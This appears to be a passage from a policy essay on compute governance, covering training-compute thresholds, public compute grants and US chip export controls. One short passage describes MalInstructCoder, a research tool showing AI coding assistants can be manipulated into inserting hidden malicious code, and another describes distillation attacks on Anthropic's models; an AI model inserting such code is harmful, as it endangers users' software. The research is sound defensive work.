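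Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the existing rules and overlooks what a threshold is for. The two sides agree about much of the evidence, since Heim and Koessler also expect the connection between compute and risk to weaken. They disagree mainly about how much a filter has to achieve. The reply works well for the 32 harmless runs in the example, because a closer look can release those developers at modest expense. It is much weaker for the two dangerous runs below the threshold, which never receive a closer look. The strength of Hooker's criticism therefore depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, and that number has probably been rising.

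### How better algorithms erode a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many tests into one scale of capability to compare models from different years. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. New models with that capability would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months.

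It is uncertain how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 two and a half years later. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods improve efficiency most in very large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. An average taken from large models may therefore exaggerate how fast small developers catch up. Leading companies also publish fewer of their methods than they once did, so others have to rediscover them or hire somebody who knows them.

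On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of the models below that level used "considerably less", according to the announcement as quoted by backslashN. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. This weakens one of the practical arguments for thresholds, because although a cloud company can still count a customer's operations, outsiders without its records evidently cannot do so reliably.

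SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold, as Kaplan's figure does. On a plain reading, most of the year's Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, which is awkward because California wrote the law with companies like Anthropic in mind. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and it may well have done so. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the strongest Claude models exceeded 10^26. AB 1's threshold of 10^25 would probably cover more of the Claude models, although Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 each model was.

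backslashN sees the figures as a problem for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large clusters of chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 10,000 H100s for 39 days, a tenth as many as a run of 10^26 FLOP would need. Those chips cost about $340 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. They would also fit in a much smaller building.

Lowering the threshold addresses this problem but covers more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26, with the yearly increase growing over time. If public estimates of training compute have been too high, as Kaplan believes, those forecasts may also be too high. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. A lower threshold makes sense if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping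 a novice to make a pathogen, and society has not improved its defences. If defences have improved enough, or if models above the threshold have proved harmless, lowering it mostly adds paperwork.

### More actors catch up while the leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders gain abilities that nobody had before. They write performance as *f_a(f_h(i))*, where *f_h* converts an investment of *i* dollars into operations and *f_a* converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *f_h*, and better algorithms raise *f_a*.

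Both effects are large at recent rates. A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms compounds to 36-fold in two years. The price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, so the combined gain is about 72-fold. A model that cost $100 million to train would then cost about $1.4 million two years later. A developer that still spent $100 million would get as much as $7.2 billion would have bought at the start, if the gains held at that scale.

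When everyone gains equally, the biggest spenders stay ahead, but the gains alone do not increase their lead in spending. The lead grows when they raise their budgets faster than others or keep their best methods private, and Pilz and colleagues find that they have done both. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The lead can shrink where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which larger budgets barely improved accuracy.

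A threshold high enough to cover only the leading developers is therefore useful for discovering new dangers, because those developers will usually meet them first, but it cannot contain the dangers for long. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", the period that Toner calls an adaptation buffer. During this period, the leading developers can use their better models to build defences. In cybersecurity, they could find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, since even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

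### Capabilities that training compute misses

Small specialised models can be dangerous even if their training compute is far below a general threshold. Pilz and colleagues mention models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, which could help someone design a biological weapon. Training AlphaFold took 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold and a millionth of California's. More recent biological models are bigger but still below both. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, though no compute threshold required them to.

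Executive Order 14110 set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it, but AlphaFold would not have. A lower threshold for one field makes sense when a possible danger is already clear from the training data, but it also covers models that biologists use to study disease.

Distillation also weakens the connection between compute and ability. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, so the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities without the compute that produced them. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to retrain much smaller models that other companies had published. One with 32 billion weights then beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming. Models trained this way may stay below a compute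 threshold that the large model crosses.

Outsiders can do the same with a company's model by sending it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that use networks of fraudulent accounts, and accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of copying the hacking abilities of leading American models. Early evidence suggests that distillers obtain 90% to 99% less data under the company's new defences. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and its figures cover only its own models. Even so, they suggest that a company can do more to narrow this gap by watching its customers than a regulator can by counting operations.

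Reinforcement learning has changed what a count of training compute should include. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. But when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. A law that counted only pretraining would miss about half the compute in such a run, though both SB 53 and the EU AI Act count later training.

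Even total training compute is an imprecise measure of capability, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one spent on pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different data and test conditions varied, so comparisons between models from the same company are safer. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan, who nevertheless considers pretraining loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute. Some developers now propose limits based on pretraining loss.

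Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of capability. It attributes this to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These models also use much more compute for each answer, and none of that compute counts as training compute.

The simplest way to get more capability from a model through inference is to have it make repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The attacker also has to recognise the one that works. This is easy with software, because the attack either gets in or doesn't, and much harder with a pathogen, because somebody would have to make and test it in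 a laboratory. Extra inference therefore leaves a bigger gap in the rules for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that extra inference could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it, which threatens the whole approach of regulating by training thresholds. But a developer who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well without substantial research. Heavy inference also needs chips, so a company that rents them out could notice it. Ord suggests that adding a second, lower threshold might keep the approach workable. However, a rule that counted inference as well as training would depend on how much people use a model, which can vary widely between customers of the same company.

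## Giving compute to research and uses that governments favour

A grant of compute can be more precise than a threshold because someone reads the proposal first. Mistakes also do less harm. If a threshold fails to cover a dangerous model, people may be hurt, whereas giving time on a public supercomputer to an uninteresting project mostly wastes that time.

Sastry and colleagues list four aims that allocating compute could serve: advancing beneficial AI ahead of other AI, spreading AI development across and within countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and pooling resources in one joint project. Existing public programmes mostly pursue the first two.

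### Who gets public compute

| Programme | Money | Computing power | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $35 million over five years for an operations centre; agencies and companies supply the machines | 1,360 H100-class chips at five publicly funded centres, plus older chips and company credits | Researchers and teachers; about 900 teams by September 2026 |
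| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | Over £350 million for the Bristol and Cambridge sites by 2030; £1 billion more for expansion | 5,448 H100-class chips in Bristol; a 72-node machine in Cambridge | Universities, companies and public bodies |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion of EU and national money for 2021–2027 | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-class chips | Start-ups, small firms and researchers |
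| IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years, over 40% of it for compute | More than 38,000 AI chips of several types, in private data centres | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The programme began as a pilot in January 2024. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, describes the operations centre that is meant to make it permanent.

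Applicants to NAIRR must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, use AI in the project and publish what they produce. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) explains the rest of the process. The team writes a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of the computing hours it needs. At least two reviewers judge the project's feasibility, the team's experience and whether it needs the machines. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies computing then matches the successful projects to machines, sometimes granting fewer hours than requested. Teams get a decision within three months, have a year to use their hours and must report on their progress. Beginners can ask for a trial allocation and get an answer in two weeks.

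BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, a guide from Bristol's supercomputing centre, lists British awards of up to 10,000 GPU hours for newcomers, up to 20,000 for smaller companies and between 50,000 and 1.4 million for large projects. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million hours in total for the large projects, in fields such as fusion, medicine and engineering biology. Applicants had to show that they had used AI chips before and that more computing power would advance their research.

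Applicants also had to review up to five other applicants' proposals, or lose their own chance of an award. Organisers kept them from scoring proposals that competed directly with their own. The best proposals had priority and a partly random draw chose among the middling ones, but officials made the final decision. In an earlier call, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, the funding agency UK Research and Innovation treated the first month as a trial for teams without a previous award. It held back most of a team's computing hours until the team had shown that its plan worked, for example by using 10,000 of them. Both calls let officials pause a project if the country urgently needed the machine for something else.

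Small European firms can get up to 5,000 hours quickly through a "playground" scheme, up to 50,000 through a "fast lane", and more after a fuller review. India negotiates prices with private data centres and pays up to 40% of the rent for approved users, rather than running one big public machine. Its largest early award went to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages. Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million hours, which is more than twice the whole British call.

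### How far such grants can steer AI

Isambard-AI, the machine in Bristol, has the computing power of about 5,400 H100 chips. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million by the end of 2025, over 180 times as many, and could have used up the British call's 8 million GPU-hours in eight hours. At 30% of peak speed, the largest possible grant in that call is enough for about 1.5 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). All the grants together are enough for about 8.6 × 10^24, which is less than the EU's threshold for a single model.

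NAIRR has been no closer to the frontier. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first machines could perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, about as many as 5,000 H100s. One old supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that and closed the same year. At full speed, the time projects received across all the machines would have totalled 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4.

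Britain plans to make its AI Research Resource twenty times larger between 2025 and 2030, doubling it about every 14 months. The size of the largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months. The EU has planned up to five gigafactories with around 100,000 AI chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. If those were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a little over twice the computing power of an H100, one site would have about a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

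Programmes this small cannot outbid the leading companies or change what they build, but they can do a lot for research that needs less compute. Even the smallest grant in the British call, 50,000 hours, provides well over ten times the compute that trained AlphaFold. Much safety research also uses models that others have already trained, so a university team can study how a published model represents a lie, or how easily its safeguards can be removed, without the budget to train one.

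A government can get nearer to the frontier by backing fewer projects. Sarvam's award allows about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of peak speed, enough to cross the European threshold. NAIRR instead divided its compute among about 900 teams. If they had shared the 1,360 H100-class chips equally and at the same time, each would have had about one and a half. Spreading compute widely brings in people whom a committee would never have picked as national champions, but it rules out projects that need thousands of chips.

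### Speeding up protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than whether they arrive. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues build on this idea and advise governments and research funders to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which give similar benefits with less risk. In AI, a method for detecting deception by a model would be a safety technology, and a program that repairs software flaws would be a defensive one. A model that only predicts protein shapes could be a substitute for a general scientific assistant in some laboratories.

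Suppose AI able to help a novice make a pathogen is three years away, and a good system for detecting outbreaks is five years away. People are exposed for two years. A grant that brings the detection system forward by a year halves the exposure. But a grant to computational biology as a whole might bring both forward by a year, in which case people are still exposed for two years, starting sooner. If it brings detection forward by a year and the dangerous AI by nine months, the exposure shrinks by only three months.

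The difference between the two effects is therefore what counts, and it is much harder to estimate than the quality of a proposal or the promise of a field. Grants also affect only the protective side, so a government that wants to delay the dangerous model has to restrict somebody's compute.

### Grants for safety and defence

A government that uses compute to favour safety research can evidently change its priorities within two years. The NAIRR Pilot made safety the theme of its first call in 2024. It asked for work on making models less vulnerable to attack and on assuring that they obey "safety guarantees", and treated medicine, the environment and other subjects as secondary. By January 2026, according to Dahan's list, interpretability, security and trust shared one of six focus areas with AI methods for scientific discovery. The other areas included automation, simulation and workforce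 training.

NSF's two-year review describes two grants that fit Sandbrink's categories well. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, lets researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large models. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether somebody could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found that this was possible. The review does not measure how much either project has improved safety.

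The British government's 2025 compute plan reserved some public capacity for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. techUK, a trade association, complained that the plan lacked detail. That year the institute launched the Alignment Project with an initial £15 million. The project offers outside researchers up to £1 million each, and Amazon supplies cloud computing.

The best-measured results come from cyber defence. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It planted flaws in widely used programs so that it could check the results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the finalists credits to run their models. In the final, in August 2025, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The average task cost about $152.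 It is hard to tell how much the free credits contributed, since DARPA also paid millions of dollars in prizes.

In March 2020, the White House, IBM and others formed a consortium that gave researchers free use of supercomputers to study COVID-19. It supported more than 100 projects, including a Duke University simulation of how two patients could safely share a ventilator. The consortium showed that governments and companies can redirect computing power within days in an emergency. Nobody has shown that it shortened the pandemic, and most of the delay in getting vaccines came from trials and manufacturing, which more computing could not have sped up much.

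### Would the work have happened anyway?

An official evaluation of the first phase of Britain's AIRR judged it a success. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, the consultants London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority said that the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting it. Because access was free, even modest benefits could outweigh the trouble. The finding on innovations has no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how many of those users would have rented chips elsewhere and invented the same thing. A companion report's central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 of public spending on AI compute has to rely on an assumption about what users would have done without that spending.

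The British call favours opportunities that "would not be possible without access" to the machines, and NAIRR's reviewers also consider whether applicants need the computing power. But applicants have a strong incentive to say they need it, and the most impressive teams are often the ones that could get chips elsewhere.

Britain's partly random draw could provide a much better measure of what the compute adds. Teams in the middle tier are roughly equal in quality, and luck decides which of them get hours. If UKRI followed the winners and losers for a few years, the difference in what they published, built and spent would be a fair estimate of the compute's effect. The estimate would be less informative about the top tier, where luck plays little part in most awards.

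It is also unclear how scarce public compute is. During the period that London Economics studied, AIRR had enough capacity for everybody who wanted it, which suggests that something else was holding back potential users. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's Sovereign AI fund, which can give up to a million hours to each start-up it backs, later received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours in three months. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million hours a year if it ran nonstop, although applicants probably requested more than they would buy, because the hours are free.

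Forecasts of demand are not much more reliable. Salmon also describes a report by the consultants Technopolis, who estimate that British demand is 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and that national programmes meet about 15% of it. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because 15% of 33 billion is nearly 5 billion, or about 100 times Isambard-AI's annual maximum. The 15% may describe only the people who answered Technopolis's survey, who came disproportionately from national facilities.

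Some places may lack skilled staff more than they lack computing power. According to techUK, the British plan named skills, software and scattered ways of applying as the greatest problems apart from the machines. OpenMined is a non-profit that offers privacy software through NAIRR. Its account, *Two Years In*, concludes that listing resources on a website is not enough and that researchers need training and close collaboration. OpenMined has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies that help, but the conclusion fits the British experience.

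Finally, a grant can work as planned and still serve harmful ends. Defenders can use MalInstructCoder to learn what to look for, but attackers can also use it to find methods to try. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Engineering biology is one of Britain's priority fields because it can produce medicines, but some of the same methods could be used to make a toxin. NAIRR requires teams to publish their results, which spreads defences quickly but can spread dangerous findings just as fast. Funders could make an exception for dangerous results, but they would have to recognise them before publication.

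### Cash instead of compute

If chips are only one of several shortages, a government might do better to give researchers money instead. At $1.80 an hour, the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, 1.4 million hours are worth about $2.5 million. A team with that money could rent the same chips, rent fewer and hire engineers, or pay for access to a leading company's model, which no public supercomputer can run without the weights. A grant of hours on one machine also limits the team to whatever chips the government bought several years ago.

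Defenders of compute grants can reply that a government gets better prices by buying in bulk and sees more of what happens. India says that its users pay about 65 rupees an hour on average, less than a dollar. A public operator can set conditions, watch for misuse and pause one project to make room for another, none of which is easy once a team has spent a cheque with a commercial cloud. And in a shortage, cash for everyone may simply raise the price of chips. (The last point is weaker than it looks, since a government that builds a supercomputer takes its chips from the same supply.)

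British companies already get something in between. A medium-sized company developing a product may count free compute for at most 35% of the project's cost, so a company that receives compute worth £350,000 must find at least another £650,000. This requirement deters frivolous applications, but also companies without money. For safety research, where teams are small and need experienced people more than thousands of chips, cash with an option to use a public machine seems the better default. Public machines make more sense for confidential work, or in an emergency, when the government may need compute that it can redirect at once.

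### Access for poorer countries

Most countries have no large AI data centre. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a survey of where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips, found them in only about thirty countries. A United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, partly to give poorer countries computing power. Supporters expect local researchers to work on languages, crops and diseases that foreign companies neglect. They also want more countries to be able to test the models foreign companies sell them.

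This need not cost much by industry standards. At $1.80 an hour, $100 million would rent over 6,000 H100s for a year, more GPUs than Isambard-AI has.

Where to put the chips is more contentious. A researcher in Nairobi can train a model in Frankfurt almost as easily as in Kenya, and European data centres have engineers nearby and steadier power. Renting abroad is therefore usually cheaper, and it leaves no ageing machine behind when funding ends. But a foreign company or government can end the arrangement, which is the only reason many governments want their own chips.

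Wider access also creates safety risks. More people could use the chips for harm, and smugglers would have more sites from which to take them to countries that cannot buy them legally. These objections are weak against grants of a few thousand hours for crop research. They are stronger against large clusters that nobody inspects, wherever they are, and a fund could require the same reporting it would expect from a rich country's laboratory.

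### A joint international laboratory

Several proposals would have governments pool their compute in one laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 because none of them could afford its machines alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also cited CERN when she announced the gigafactory plan in 2025.

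A joint laboratory could let its members share the cost of research that none would fund alone, and give smaller countries a say in it. It could also keep dangerous experiments in one secure place. Its members would have less reason to race each other if they all owned the results. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes furthest, proposing a single laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while its members ban such work everywhere else.

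Money is one obstacle to an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN. Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of about $40 billion a year in late 2026, while CERN spends roughly $1.5 billion a year. Another obstacle is secrecy. CERN publishes its results and welcomes visiting scientists, but a laboratory with the world's most capable model would have to guard the weights against spies, including those of its own members. If China joined, the other members would have to reconcile its access with the export controls that deny it chips. If China did not join, it might see the laboratory as a rival's weapons programme.

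The laboratory would also be one more competitor in the race unless other developers were banned. But a ban would strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on a few companies, since there would be only one developer and its leaders would hold enormous power.

A laboratory that only did safety research would avoid most of these difficulties. It could study published models and share what it found, without competing to build the most advanced ones. For $400 million a year, 1% of Anthropic's recent rate of spending, it could rent about 25,000 H100s at the same $1.80 an hour, nearly five times what Isambard-AI has. However much public compute it had, it would still need companies to let it examine their best models. Some people instead want the law to require companies to devote a minimum share of their own compute to safety.

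## Withholding chips from other countries

Governments can also change who has compute by blocking chip exports. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit how many advanced AI chips reach China. These controls require a government licence before listed goods or technology leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and issues the licences. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau argues that such chips let China train AI models that could improve its weapons and surveillance.

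Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a shipment from Taiwan to China does not pass through the United States. The bureau covers such shipments with its foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses at least one of the three.

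### Measuring a chip

The main test for a controlled chip is its total processing performance, or TPP. The bureau's control list, as it appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number.

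An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip processes them twice as fast but they are half as long. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the strictest category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

A designer could try to get round this limit by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones, so the bureau also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.5. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls in the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. A second category, with lighter rules, covers chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least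 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips for home computers are exempt from both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

### The licence decision

Exporters of controlled chips must find out where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them. The rules are strictest for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which the rules call Country Group D:5. This group has more than twenty members, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

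Since November 2023, the same treatment has applied to a company's foreign subsidiaries. For example, the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing also needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied.

The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, even with goods that other buyers in the same country may be able to get without one. Huawei has been on it since 2019. In December 2024 the bureau added 140 more organisations, most of them connected with chipmaking, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024) describe in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

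A licence application for AI chips must include a purchase order and the total processing performance of the whole shipment, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally approves no more than the quantity ordered. Officials start out expecting to approve a licence, expecting to refuse it, or ready to judge the case on its merits. Under the 2023 rule, they expected to refuse licences for embargoed countries and approve most others, so a buyer's nationality usually mattered more than its plans for the chips.

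Officials decide whether to allow a sale before it happens, and export controls give them no way to check the buyer's promises afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls rely on officials being able to verify who is using the chips, notice when somebody diverts them through a third country, and stop restricted companies from getting the same computing power through a cloud. Smugglers have exploited this weakness, and chips that report their location could reduce it.

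### Machines and memory

A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so the United States also restricts the supplies that chip factories need. The October 2022 rule covered machines for advanced chipmaking and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of the most important machines, adopted their own controls in 2023. ASML has never sold an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, because the Dutch government has refused a licence since 2019.

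In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its export controls to cover more chipmaking machines, more foreign-made equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. A Chinese company with a finished processor still needs this memory to make a useful AI chip.

These controls slowed Chinese chipmakers but did not stop them. By 2023 SMIC, the largest of them, was making chips for Huawei's phones that were roughly comparable to those TSMC had introduced five years earlier. SMIC made them on older lithography machines by exposing some layers of each chip several times. This takes longer and tends to spoil more chips, so it is a costly way to supply data centres.

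Huawei also got chips from TSMC. The research centre CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, believing it was supplying another customer. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and Huawei's leading chip uses two. The bureau responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

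### Chips that fit under the limit

The bureau has repeatedly changed its rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. The 2022 rule required a licence only if a chip was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the data rate to 400 and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 could do as much AI arithmetic as the H100.

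In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of communication speed and introduced TPP and performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to make resale to China harder. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside both categories. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal for inference because a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer.

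| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 3,350 | Free until late 2023, then licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then licence |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | Refusal expected until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Refusal expected |

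In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, because of the chip's memory and communication speeds. It reversed course that summer and agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

The largest change in approach was a plan for worldwide quotas. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, or to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for 18 allies and for small orders in most other countries. Countries that were neither among these allies nor under embargo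 would each have had a basic quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies that met security conditions could have exceeded this quota.

Such a quota limits how much compute a country can pass on to China, even if nobody catches the smugglers. It also restricts chip sales to countries that have done nothing wrong, and many of them objected, as did the chip industry. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the quotas.

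In January 2026 the administration began allowing sales to China of chips much better than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) promises a case-by-case decision for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200. The conditions are strict on paper:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale.
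- China's total for each product may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and may not serve military users.

A buyer that rents out the chips also must not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. It is hard to see how an American official would detect a breach of that condition in a Chinese data centre.

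The limit of half is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could have 500,000, equal to about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply it had at the end of 2025. Oddly, the policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so officials still expect to refuse the same chip to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. In practice, the first obstacle was Chinese approval. Nvidia said in February 2026 that it had American approval for small quantities but no revenue from them yet, and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

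### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

For years a Chinese company could rent American chips that it was not allowed to import. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. By late 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Concern about such rentals grew in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

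That month the government issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, not only, as Johnson wrote, in the embargoed countries. It also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

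Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP. This is about 760 H100s. Running at 30% of peak speed, they could perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is below the European threshold for a single model but about twice what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule adds together data centres networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. A customer could still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres, but would struggle to train one large model on them.

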